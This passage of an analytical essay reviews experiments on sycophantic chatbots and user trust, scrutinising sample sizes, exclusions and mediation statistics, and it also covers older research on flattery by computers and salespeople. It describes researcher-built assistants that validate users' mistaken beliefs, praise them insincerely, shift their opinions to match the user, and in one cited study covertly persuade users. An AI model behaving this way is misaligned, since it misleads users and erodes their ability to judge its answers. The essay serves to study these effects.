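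People's behavior fits the claim somewhat better. Of the 29 who relied on the agreeable assistant throughout, 16 had not seen the correct answers and 13 had. If the halves were equal, that is 64% and 52%, both well below the 94% for ordinary ChatGPT. So some people seem to have stopped relying on the assistant without being shown that it was wrong. But the numbers are small. If the three ChatGPT users who did not rely on it throughout were all in the half that saw no answers, the comparison in that half is 16 out of 25 against 22 out of 25, which could still be chance (p ≈ 0.10).

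The strongest evidence comes from written comments by the 16 people who kept relying on the agreeable assistant without seeing any answers. Fifteen of them said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and twelve said they thought so because it tended to agree with them. Carro's behavioural measure therefore counts at least 15 people as trusting the assistant even though they said they did not. At most 14 of the 50 people in the agreeable group relied on it throughout without calling it unreliable.

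Many participants called the assistant unreliable, yet questionnaire scores hardly changed. This may be because participants first filled in the questionnaire before using the assistant, when they could only rate language models in general. If they did the same afterwards, they could have thought badly of this version without thinking worse of the technology. Other comments are consistent with this explanation. Most people in the agreeable group said they would continue to use language models, and 38% said they would do so under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT or with a prompt that didn't ask the model to consider their beliefs.

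### Exaggerated agreement and excluded participants

Those participants attributed the agreement to the custom version or to the prompt that Carro had told them to enter, so it is risky to apply the result to commercial assistants. Someone who opens a special version of ChatGPT, enters a prescribed prompt and gets gushing agreement has good reason to suspect that the agreement is part of the experiment. She has much less reason to be suspicious when an assistant she uses every day accepts a wrong date in its usual tone. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was "highly exaggerated" and that the experiment cannot separate the effect of the agreement's tone from that of its substance.

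The exclusions are a more serious weakness. Carro rejected 70 submissions, 41% of the total, because participants had not followed the instructions or because the agreeable assistant had put accuracy ahead of agreement. The second reason could remove people only from the group that used the agreeable assistant, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

It is unclear which way this biased the result. The agreeable assistant could correct only participants who had guessed wrong, so excluding those it corrected would leave a larger share who had guessed right and for whom its agreement was accurate. That should have raised trust. But the excluded participants had seen the assistant correct a mistake, and might have found it more worth consulting than the others did.

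Exclusions from the agreeable group alone could not have reversed the result. Even if all 70 excluded people had been in that group and had relied on the assistant throughout, the group's share would have been 99 out of 120, or 83%. Exclusions from the other group could matter more. If 20 of the 70 had used ordinary ChatGPT and ignored its answers, that group's share would fall from 94% to 67%. Carro does not report how many of the 70 came from each group.

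### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

People can also rate a sycophantic assistant about as highly as a more candid one after using it on a problem with better and worse solutions. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to debug two programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted people's incomes and the other predicted wine quality. Every student used a high-sycophancy chatbot for one program and a low-sycophancy chatbot for the other, for 10 to 15 minutes each.

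Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before either replied, a separate model with access to the solutions listed the misconceptions it found in the student's question. The high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to validate them. The low-sycophancy chatbot had no such instructions, and the list alone led it to correct most of them. In the paper's example, the first chatbot tells a mistaken student that their insight is well-founded, while the second says "Great idea" and then starts correcting some misconceptions. The more candid chatbot was therefore friendly too, unlike the curt "objective" assistant that Naveed and Fain tested.

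Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the programs with the low-sycophancy chatbot and only 5% with the high-sycophancy one. Yet they rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, with no significant differences. They did give the low-sycophancy chatbot more credit for suggesting alternative ideas, felt more engaged when using it and believed they had improved the program more.

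Bo and colleagues summarise the ratings as equal, but a sample of 24 is too small to support that. They chose that number to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a difference of 0.3, which is about the size of the leads in the *Science* live chats about personal conflicts. They would probably have detected a very large drop in trust.

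In interviews afterwards, seven students described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot simply endorsing their ideas. Another five noticed something else, such as tone or formatting, and twelve noticed nothing. The paper's figure of 71% who failed to detect the sycophancy combines the last two groups. Some of them might have spotted it with more time, and several recalled differences only when the interviewer pressed them.

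Twelve of the students described real chatbots giving inconsistent answers to keep agreeing, and one said the agreement made them wary enough that they would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Knowing that chatbots do this was evidently not enough for most students to recognise it while working on a difficult task.

They could also run the programs and see the scores, but a poor score didn't show whether they or the chatbot were at fault. One student blamed a worse result with the high-sycophancy chatbot on having asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because the questions had not been open-ended enough. By contrast, someone who learns that Napoleon died in May, just after an assistant has praised her for saying March, can't easily blame herself for the assistant's reply.

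A candid chatbot can even lose trust by being right. The low-sycophancy chatbot correctly told one student that the income program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. The student, who believed otherwise, ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability, still convinced that the chatbot was wrong.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

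No published experiment appears to have repeated Carro's comparison of trust in an agreeable assistant and an ordinary one on factual questions. Naveed and Fain tested how well their assistants held on to correct answers, but they collected trust ratings only from discussions of policy. Sun and Wang measured trust after conversations about opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people thought a more sycophantic chatbot was less useful, which is consistent with Carro's finding, though some of their tasks have no right answer.

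The closest test is by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. Depending on the condition, GPT-4.5 was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. In every condition, it agreed with the student on two of those four and always disagreed on the fifth. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not.

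The table shows how likely students said they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation (on a 1 to 7 scale) and how many adopted its answer to the fifth question.

| Record on the first four questions | Rating, answers shown | Rating, answers not shown | Adopted its answer, answers shown | Adopted its answer, answers not shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 4.5 | 95% | 90% |
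| Right half the time | 3.9 | 3.9 | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 3.9 | 61% | 89% |

When students saw the correct answers, they rated the assistant that was always wrong 1.6 points lower than the one that was always right. When they didn't see them, the gap was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and they followed both assistants about equally often. In a third experiment, students were randomly assigned to see the answers or not, and the last question was one that each student had confidently got right. Among those who saw the answers, 67% gave up their correct answer for an assistant that had always been right before, and 21% did so for one that had always been wrong. Among those who didn't, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

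This fits Carro's questionnaire, where trust fell clearly only among people who saw the answers. It doesn't explain why some participants who hadn't seen the answers still called the agreeable assistant unreliable in their comments. They probably noticed that it agreed every time, and enthusiastically, which they could tell without knowing any answers. Jones and colleagues made their assistant agree half the time regardless of its accuracy, so students couldn't judge its reliability from how often it agreed.

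People ordinarily think better of an adviser who agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people who got no feedback put more trust in advisers who confidently agreed with them. This is reasonable if the adviser reached the answer independently, because the agreement is then evidence that the answer is right, but not if the adviser is only repeating what it has heard. An assistant that agreed subtly might therefore gain trust on factual questions as long as nobody checked its answers. Carro's experiment can't rule this out, because its assistant agreed too obviously.

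Praise itself doesn't seem to put people off in these tasks either. Jones and colleagues found that when a student and the assistant started out disagreeing, the odds that the student would adopt the assistant's answer were about 2.5 times as high if the assistant flattered the student in its first message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the assistant may have flattered students who were already easier to persuade. But the result is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of flattery on factual questions.

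*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* offers a further hint. In its experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three must be even, and they were never told whether they had found it. The experiment measured people's confidence in their own guesses, not their trust in the chatbot, so it does not repeat Carro's, but it did record who left early. When the chatbot picked new examples to fit the person's guess, 1.8% failed to give a final confidence rating. When it gave random sets of even numbers, 16.1% failed to, perhaps because these examples were more confusing or because having a guess contradicted is discouraging. Nonetheless, 29.5% of the people who gave a final guess after seeing random examples found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those whose examples fitted their guess.

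## Praise combined with a shifting opinion: the two-by-two experiment

Carro's assistant both praised people and agreed with them, so either behaviour could have made them suspicious. Sun and Wang varied the two separately. They randomly assigned 224 adults in the United States to discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Each version either moved towards the user's opinion or kept a balanced one, and was either complimentary or neutral in manner. The version that moved towards the user's opinion seemed less authentic than the balanced one when both were complimentary, but more authentic when both were neutral.

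Sun and Wang conclude that adapting to the user lowers trust in a complimentary agent and raises it in a neutral one. Their evidence about trust is much weaker than their evidence about authenticity, because they don't compare how much the four groups trusted their agents.

### Four versions of the same discussion

In a pretest, 45% of people viewed self-driving cars favourably and 40% unfavourably, so the experiment was likely to include participants on both sides. Every agent began by mentioning both the promise and the problems of the technology, then asked for the user's opinion. Suppose a user answers that she wouldn't trust a car whose sensors might fail. These invented replies follow the style of the paper's sample chats.

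| | Adapts to her opinion | Keeps a balanced opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | "What a sharp point! You're so right, those sensors really do struggle in heavy rain." | "What a sharp point! Sensors do struggle in heavy rain. But they never get tired or distracted, which is exciting too!" |
| Neutral | "The evidence supports this concern. Sensors perform poorly in heavy rain." | "Sensors perform poorly in heavy rain. However, they are not subject to fatigue or distraction." |

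The sample chats show that a "balanced" agent could feel quite different depending on whether it was complimentary or neutral. The complimentary one tells a worried user that it understands why a recent crash troubles him before it mentions human error. The neutral one answers an enthusiast with a list of regulatory gaps, job losses and costs, and hardly acknowledges what he said, so he may have felt it was opposing him more than giving a balanced view.

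### Three possible routes to trust

Sun and Wang proposed that the agents would affect trust through three impressions. One was psychological reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. They measured it by asking participants how annoyed they felt and how much they had looked for flaws in the replies. Reactance averaged 2.09 for the adapting agents and 2.75 for the balanced ones (d of about 0.4). Compliments from the agent made no significant difference to reactance.

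Compliments increased social presence, the sense that someone is there. It averaged 4.10 out of 7 for the complimentary agents and 3.56 for the neutral ones.

The third impression was perceived authenticity. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the replies felt artificial, that they seemed insincere, and that the agent was pretending to please its users. Stronger agreement meant lower authenticity. Sun and Wang expected an adapting agent to seem less authentic, which would work against the gain from lower reactance.

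They then estimated how much each impression contributed to cognitive trust, affective trust, and the intention to keep using the chatbot and recommend it. Cognitive trust is close to performance trust. Affective trust is an emotional bond, measured with items such as feeling a personal loss if the chatbot were no longer available. Sessions averaged 5.8 minutes, which is little time to form such a bond. The table gives the estimates in scale points, with 95% confidence intervals.

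| Route | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting, through lower reactance | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28) |
| Compliments, through social presence | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| Compliments combined with adapting, through authenticity | −0.16 (−0.37 to −0.01) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.05) | −0.12 (−0.24 to −0.05) |

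The last row shows how much the effect of adapting changes when the agent is complimentary instead of neutral. Sun and Wang say lower reactance helped on all three outcomes, but the interval for affective trust includes zero. This makes sense, because people can stop feeling pushed without becoming fond of a chatbot.

### The pattern in authenticity

Averaged over the two manners, adapting had no detectable effect on authenticity (p = 0.81). The averages for the four groups show why.

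| Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Adapting | Balanced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 | −0.48 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 | +0.38 |

The interaction is the difference between the two differences:

−0.48 − 0.38 = −0.86 points.

The interaction between manner and stance has a p-value of 0.033 and a partial eta squared of 0.02, which means it accounts for 2% of the variation in authenticity ratings that the other effects leave unexplained. Differences among people who used the same agent account for far more of the variation than the interaction does.

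Neither row is convincing alone. Each average has a printed standard error of about 0.2, so the gap between the complimentary agents is about 1.7 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.09) and the gap between the neutral ones about 1.3 (p ≈ 0.19). Sun and Wang nevertheless call the first gap significant. Their data provide some evidence that adapting affects complimentary and neutral agents differently, but don't establish that it harms a complimentary agent or helps a neutral one.

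Sun and Wang planned for a medium-sized interaction, which would have required only 128 people, but the one they found is much smaller. If their estimate of its size is correct, an identical experiment with 224 new people would reach significance only about 58% of the time.

### Was trust actually lower?

The obvious test is to compare the four groups' trust ratings. Sun and Wang made this kind of comparison for authenticity, but their results section includes none for either kind of trust or for the intention to continue, and it doesn't give the groups' averages. The claim that flattery lowered trust is based only on the indirect effects in the last row of the table of routes.

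An indirect effect is the product of two numbers, here the interaction's effect on authenticity and the slope that relates authenticity to trust. For cognitive trust,

−0.86 × slope = −0.16, so slope ≈ 0.19.

People who rated their agent one point more authentic therefore tended to trust it about 0.19 points more. Applying this slope to each manner separately gives the estimated effect of adapting through authenticity:

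complimentary agent: −0.48 × 0.19 ≈ −0.09
neutral agent: +0.38 × 0.19 ≈ +0.07.

The "lower trust" in the flattering agent is a difference of less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, while lower reactance is estimated to have raised cognitive trust in adapting agents by 0.25 points. If the two effects added up, an agent that flattered and adapted would be trusted about 0.16 points more than one that flattered and stayed balanced. They may not add up, because the estimates come from separate analyses, the reactance figure is an average over both manners, and someone who finds an agent insincere will probably also find it annoying. But the published numbers are at least as compatible with a rise in trust as with a fall.

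A more serious problem is that the slope is only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign people to find an agent authentic, as with feeling understood in the three-week study. Suppose half of the participants like chatbots and rate authenticity 5 and trust 6, while the other half rate them 3 and 4. Across everyone, one more point of authenticity goes with one more point of trust, even if authenticity has no influence on trust. A mediation analysis would then estimate that adapting lowered trust in the complimentary agent by 0.48 points through authenticity, even though the true effect through authenticity was zero.

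Sun and Wang adjust for people's earlier attitudes to AI, their familiarity with ChatGPT and their interest in the topic. This should remove some of the bias, but not the influence of anything they didn't measure, such as a good mood. Trust could also have affected how authentic the agent seemed. Participants rated both in the same questionnaire, and someone who had decided that the agent was unreliable might then have called it insincere. The analysis therefore estimates how large the effect would be if the proposed explanation were correct, but doesn't show that it is correct.

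The intervals are also less reassuring than they look. The one for cognitive trust barely excludes zero, ending at −0.01. Those for affective trust and intention stay further from zero, but they are only 0.15 and 0.19 wide, when one would expect about 0.3 from the printed standard errors of 0.08. Intervals from resampling, the method used here, needn't match that estimate exactly, but they seldom miss it by so much. *The "Goldilocks Zone"* (2021) found that too many published confidence intervals in mediation tests just exclude zero, and it links the excess to questionable research practices. That is a reason to want a replication before relying on the interval for cognitive trust, though it is not evidence of anything improper here.

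Later accounts have dropped the distinction between direct and indirect effects. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites the experiment as showing that sycophancy reduces trust when it comes with high friendliness. The original paper doesn't report whether people who used the flattering, adapting agent reported less trust than the other participants, though a reader of the later account would naturally assume they did.

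Related experiments have made direct comparisons. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and whether it tailored its messages to the user's context. Among about 400 people, neither emotional trust nor trust in the chatbot's competence differed significantly across the four combinations. That experiment did not vary whether the chatbot changed its opinion. Song and colleagues compared stances and found average trust ratings of 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced people's views and 4.56 for one that opposed them. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than both others, but the gap of 0.32 between the other two is well within the margin of error for groups of under thirty. It would not be surprising, then, if Sun and Wang's four groups had trusted their agents about equally.

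### Did people notice the difference in manner?

The interaction is interesting only if participants could tell the agents apart. Sun and Wang asked participants how complimentary the agents were, and the published averages on a seven-point scale were 4.97 for the complimentary agents and 4.81 for the neutral ones, a tiny difference. In a similar check in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), warm chatbots averaged 5.66 and neutral ones 4.78.

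The small gap of 0.16 may be a misprint. An earlier version of the paper reports a standard error of 0.11 for each average, which would put that gap about one standard error from zero. But the test in that version, F = 9.18, implies a gap of three standard errors, or nearly 0.5. That version also gives 4.81 as the average for both kinds of agent, so at least one average in it must be wrong. A second pretest with 98 people found a gap of 0.70. Participants in the main experiment probably noticed a difference, but its size is uncertain.

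It is also unclear what participants noticed. In the earlier version, the items in this check cover whether the agent was warm, empathetic, personal or willing to listen, but not whether it gave praise. Sun and Wang acknowledge that their neutral manner may have been formal as well as free of compliments. In the sample chats, the complimentary agent gushes and chats like a friend, so the clash with a shifting opinion might come from its praise, its informality or both. The earlier version also includes an instruction for the neutral adapting agent to "align with and compliment the user's inputs". "Compliment" may be a slip for "complement", but if GPT-4o took it literally, the neutral agent would have given some compliments too.

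People were not very good at spotting the shift in opinion either. When asked whether the agent had changed its position to match theirs, those with an adapting agent averaged 4.58 and those with a balanced one averaged 4.01. The second figure is about the midpoint of the scale, so people whose agent was told to hold its position were, on average, unsure whether it had done so.

*How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), an announcement from Sun's own university, the University of Florida, states that the shifting opinions became much less noticeable without the compliments. This is a plausible explanation for the whole pattern, and Sun says in the announcement that subtle adaptation is much harder to detect. But the paper reports how noticeable the shift was only for the complimentary and neutral agents combined, so it does not show whether people detected the shift less often when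 the agent was neutral.

### What made people suspicious

Participants' written comments are better evidence of what bothered them. Twenty-six people who had used the complimentary, adapting agent expressed scepticism about it, which is nearly half of that group if the groups were equal in size (56 people each). A 24-year-old man called the agent "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man" whom people tend not to take seriously. A 34-year-old woman complained that it "agreed with everything I said but didn't really add much information".

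Both object to constant agreement, which the neutral adapting agent was also supposed to provide, and neither mentions compliments. Perhaps the compliments drew attention to the agreement or suggested a motive for it. When an agent calls every remark brilliant, users may see its change of mind as another attempt to please them. They could take the same change of mind as a response to evidence if the agent used a flat, official tone. One man with the neutral adapting agent thought it had agreed because "I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". Another thought it was fine for an AI to adjust its position if the user's arguments were valid.

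A good adviser changes her mind when someone gives her a good argument, and an agent that repeats the same pros and cons whatever it hears may seem not to be listening. This would explain why adapting could make a neutral agent seem more authentic. But the adapting agent had instructions to align with users whether or not their arguments were good, and nobody could tell this from a single conversation.

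Compliments did not bother everyone. Thirteen participants liked being asked to consider other viewpoints while the agent acknowledged their own, and the examples Sun and Wang quote come from people who talked to the complimentary, balanced agent. A 46-year-old woman was pleased that it had "validated my side" and still given her something to think about. The political experiments did not test this combination of affirming the person and presenting facts from both sides, but it seems to have been well received, at least in a short chat about cars.

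The comments are limited as evidence because Sun and Wang chose them to illustrate themes, not to measure differences between the groups. They also don't say how many people were sceptical of the other three agents. One man praised an agent for points that "pleasantly countered" his statements, even though he was in the complimentary, adapting group. Either the agent had not adapted much, or he mistook a little resistance for independence.

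Participants' opinions of self-driving cars also slightly support the idea that plain agreement is more credible. Among people who began with a positive or negative view, 72.9% of those who used the neutral adapting agent kept or strengthened that view, compared with 57.1% of those who used the neutral balanced one. With around 50 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance. Average attitudes did not change significantly.

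Other experiments support the basic pattern. In the *Science* experiments, where Cheng and colleagues measured trust directly, warmth also erased the sycophantic assistant's lead in moral trust among the written replies. Carro's participants lost confidence in an assistant whose agreement was exaggerated. Yu and Rau found that trust fell when replies were more effusive, although praise and agreement increased together in their study. These results suggest that people find plain agreement more credible than agreement with compliments. Sun and Wang found modest evidence of this for authenticity, but only a hint of it for trust.

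We don't yet know whether this result holds for more personal subjects. Few people are personally invested in self-driving cars, and Sun and Wang chose the topic partly because it is less political than most. Yu and Rau found that trust fell most visibly in conflicts at work and over tasks. In personal conflicts about a relationship, the most effusive replies even seemed warmer than sycophantic ones. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister may welcome compliments that would make her suspicious in a discussion of self-driving cars.

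## When people know the praise is insincere

Some people who discussed self-driving cars with a gushing, agreeable chatbot dismissed it as a yes man. But people can enjoy a compliment even when they know it is worthless. A few experiments have tested this by telling participants outright that the praise means nothing.

### A computer that praised at random

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, by Miura and Nittono, describes the game. The player thought of an animal, and the computer asked yes-or-no questions before making a guess. When it guessed wrong, the player typed in a new question to help it next time, and the computer commented on the question. One group got praise and believed that it reflected what they had typed. A second group got praise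 after the researchers had told them that the comments had no basis. A third group got generic feedback.

Players who knew the praise was empty still felt better, thought they had performed better, and had a higher opinion of the interaction and the computer than those who got generic feedback. They responded much like the players who thought the praise was sincere. Nass and Yen report in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop* that the players who knew the praise was empty even considered the computer just as smart, although they had heard that it had no way of evaluating them.

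The baseline was generic feedback rather than criticism, so the flattering computer didn't do better merely by being less unpleasant. The evidence that insincere praise works as well as sincere praise is weaker. With about 14 people in each group, Cohen's d has a margin of error of about 0.74, so the experiment would probably have missed an advantage of half a standard deviation for sincere praise. Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find, since only large differences reach significance.

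The players also had no reason to think that the computer wanted anything from them. Handing out compliments at random seems eccentric, but it seems manipulative when the aim is to make a sale.

### Later versions of the game

Miura and Nittono repeated the game with 60 students in Japan and excluded ten for extreme answers. They told everyone that the program was an AI still in training and that its comments were random. The program guessed only about one animal in 24 correctly. One group got mostly praise, for example for being good at writing questions, another got mostly criticism, and a third got no comments.

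| Average rating | Mostly praise | Mostly criticism | No comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability of the computer (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 3.69 | 4.58 |
| Own calmness (3 to 12) | 8.59 | 7.31 | 7.25 |
| Computer's performance (1 to 10) | 3.43 | 3.82 | 4.31 |
| Wish to continue the game (1 to 10) | 4.29 | 3.85 | 4.20 |

Praise made the students calmer, but it didn't make them like the computer any better than silence did. The design allows the split that the *Science* experiments could not make, between the appeal of praise and the unpleasantness of criticism:

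4.61 − 3.69 = (4.61 − 4.58) + (4.58 − 3.69) = 0.03 + 0.89.

Nearly all of the gap in likeability came from criticism. The 0.03 has a margin of error of about half a point, so empty praise may still have had modest appeal. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

The students may not have fully believed the comments were random. When Miura and Nittono asked them how much the comments had reflected their performance, those who got praise averaged 4.71 out of 10. However, students who got no comments averaged 4.60, so perhaps many just picked a number near the middle.

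In another experiment, Miura and Nittono gave 72 students a quiz and did not tell them that the computer's comments were random. The students rated the flattering computer as less responsible and sensible than the silent one (3.52 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale). Some found its comments hard to believe or annoying, and the researchers suspect that they took the compliments as sarcasm. But the critical computer scored only 3.60, so the students may have objected to any running commentary.

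When Johnson, Gardner and Wiles repeated the guessing game in 2004, they found the flattery effect only in people with a lot of computer experience. Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, report that these people felt better after flattery, rated the computer's performance more highly and tended to believe it was telling the truth. According to Miura and Nittono, however, flattery did not make them like the computer more. Most computer users in an informal survey had expected experienced people to be less inclined to treat a computer as a person. Daily use of a chatbot may therefore offer little protection against its compliments, although a difference between subgroups in one experiment is weak evidence.

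Attempts to confirm related effects have also had mixed results. Chiasson (2004) found that children responded positively to software whether or not it behaved socially toward them. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) argued in *Are People Polite to Computers?* that people are polite to machines, but a 2020 experiment with robots by Leichtmann and Nitsch did not support that conclusion.

In the second of two experiments in Eun-Ju Lee's *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers?* (2010), people found a flattering computer more socially attractive than one that made generic comments, but they were more suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answer. The suspicion disappeared when they had to do a second task at the same time, which suggests that doubting a flatterer takes some effort. The first experiment fits poorly with the idea that suspicion comes from careful thought,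 because only people who scored low on rationality became less willing to accept a flattering computer's suggestions.

### Flatterers with something to gain

Research on shopping deals with flatterers who want something. In 1994 Friestad and Wright introduced the term persuasion knowledge for what consumers know about persuasion attempts, including the tactics and likely motives. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) argue in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* that people use this knowledge when they infer a motive behind a salesperson's behaviour, which depends on how easily the motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

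Campbell and Kirmani found that a visible ulterior motive lowered people's opinion of a salesperson, but that mentally busy customers were less likely to take the motive into account. When a salesperson praises a jacket that a customer is trying on, the motive is fairly obvious, more so than if the praise comes after the customer has paid. But a customer who is also comparing two jackets, checking the price and making conversation may not consider why the salesperson is being so nice.

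This may be one reason people judge someone who flatters them more kindly than onlookers do, as Roos Vonk found in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002). Vanity may be another, because the person being flattered would like the compliment to be true and the onlooker has nothing to gain from believing it. If chatbot users are kinder only because they are busy, they should judge the flattery as harshly as a stranger would when they reread the chat at leisure the next day. If they are kinder because they want to believe the praise, they should still be more forgiving than the stranger.

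Onlookers can also dislike a flatterer out of envy. *Observing flattery*, a study by Chan and Sengupta, looks at compliments that seem sincere to the people who overhear them. HKUST (2016), an account by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes four experiments in which people observed a salesperson flattering another customer's dress sense. Their considered opinion of the salesperson could be favourable even when their immediate reaction was negative, and the first experiment traced the negative reaction to envy. An onlooker's harsher rating therefore doesn't prove that she noticed something the recipient missed.

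Recognising persuasion doesn't always lower ratings. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which thinking about persuasion made a message more credible. The effect seems to depend on what people conclude about the motive, as well as whether they think about it.

### A compliment that outlasts the suspicion

Chan and Sengupta's earlier paper, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), concerns people who see through a compliment. They distinguish an explicit attitude, a person's considered opinion, from an implicit one, an automatic reaction. In the experiments, as described by HKUST (2010), participants read a leaflet from a department store that praised their fashion sense. The store could not have known anything about their clothes and was plainly trying to sell them some. Participants who had only five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far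 more favourably than those who could take their time.

In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose.

The 54% is about what we would expect if people had no preference. Their suspicion seems to have cancelled the leaflet's appeal without turning them against the store, and three days later the appeal had returned. The size of the increase is uncertain. A separate account by HKUST mentions 55 students in one of the studies with a three-day delay. If the coupon experiment was about that size, with equal groups, the 26-point difference has a margin of error of about 24 points.

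The explanation is also open to question, because quick and unhurried answers needn't come from two separate attitudes. People may have a single favourable reaction that they correct if they have time, and after three days they may remember the store but not why they distrusted it. The coupon results would fit either explanation.

Bad news about the store, such as high prices or a limited range of clothes, lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their automatic one. Flattery had little effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities, apparently because they had less need of the store's approval.

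Users keep coming back to a chatbot, unlike a leaflet. Each visit brings another compliment and another chance to notice that the chatbot praises everything, so the three-day result might fade or grow stronger with repetition.

### Telling users that their chatbot flatters

Carro's participants who noticed the agreement called the assistant unreliable, but they weren't randomly assigned to notice it and may have been more sceptical to begin with. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of user discussions of ChatGPT, positive feelings about it in about 10%, and reports of damaged trust in only 1.3%. It shows that some people welcome behaviour they recognise as sycophantic, but it also has a selection problem, because people who post about a chatbot aren't typical of those who use it.

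The warning-label experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues avoids this problem because it randomly assigned which participants were told about the sycophancy. Everyone chatted with the same sycophantic assistant. The researchers tested a plain AI label, which made no detectable difference, and two warnings that stayed above the chat throughout. The shorter warning added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The longer one also mentioned harm to social relationships and well-being.

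| Change from no label (Cohen's d) | Shorter warning | Longer warning |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Return intention | −0.15 | −0.11 |

All of these drops are statistically significant but small. For moral trust, a randomly chosen person who saw the shorter warning would give a higher rating than someone who saw no label about 45% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the warning had no effect. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, and five of the eight effects in the table are smaller.

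Neither warning detectably changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, even though they knew the assistant might agree with anything. Chan and Sengupta similarly found that a favourable feeling persisted alongside a less favourable opinion, but this study measured the feeling with a questionnaire that people could answer at leisure.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that the warnings offset the inflated trust in the assistant. Their experiment can't show by how much, because every participant used a sycophantic assistant. In the *Science* live chats, participants trusted the sycophantic assistant more than a disapproving one, with a d of about 0.3. On that rough comparison, the shorter warning would remove a little over half of the difference in moral trust and about a third in performance trust.

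The warning also told people only what the chatbot *may* do, not what it had done in their own conversation. A man who is sure he treated his brother fairly can accept the warning and still think the chatbot agreed with him because he was right. People who caught the assistant contradicting itself to please them might react much more strongly. But some of the fall may have come from people giving the more critical answers they thought the warning called for.

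Neither warning mentioned a motive for the chatbot's behavior. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) told some participants their chatbot's motive, although the chatbot used facts and evidence to promote a policy and was not designed to flatter. They randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to see no label, a label identifying the chatbot as AI, or that label and the chatbot's instructions, which included persuading the user and concealing this aim.

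Compared with the AI label alone, disclosing the instructions made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.49). They also rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative and the chatbot about 5 points colder on a scale from 0 to 100. But they hardly became angry, and they didn't leave early. Only two messages were required, but they sent an average of 3.4, compared with 3.0 from people who saw no label. Some may have stayed to argue, since they also reported more counterarguing. The researchers did not ask whether people trusted the chatbot or would use it again.

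Research on salespeople suggests that people's reactions to flattery would also depend on the motive they see behind it. No experiment described here has told users, in a banner for example, that an assistant praises them because its developer wants them to come back. The small effects of the existing warnings may therefore underestimate how people would react if they thought someone was flattering them for profit.

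### Return visits and other people's chats

If people respond to a chatbot's flattery as they did to the department store's leaflet, those who recognise it should say they trust the assistant less but return to it anyway. The warning experiment modestly supports the first half of this prediction. Return intention fell about as much as trust, which seems to contradict the second half, but the prediction concerns what people do later, when the suspicion is no longer fresh. A stated intention is a considered judgment, and Chan and Sengupta found that people adjust such judgments when they see through a compliment.

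Researchers could test this by having people chat with a sycophantic and a neutral assistant, warning half of them about the sycophantic one, and letting them choose between the two either immediately or three days later. If the warning made people avoid the sycophantic assistant when they chose immediately but not after the delay, the pattern would match the coupon results. The experiment would need to be much larger than the original. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 54% to 64%, it would need about 375 people in each of the groups it compared.

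Vonk's result also implies that people reading someone else's chat should judge a flattering assistant more harshly than its user does. None of the AI experiments described so far tested this prediction by having both rate the same conversation. In the written scenarios of the *Science* experiments, participants imagined being the person who asked for advice, so they were somewhere between recipients and onlookers. Yu and Rau's readers gave lower ratings to effusive replies, but no one had received those replies in a real conversation, so there is no user's rating to compare with theirs.

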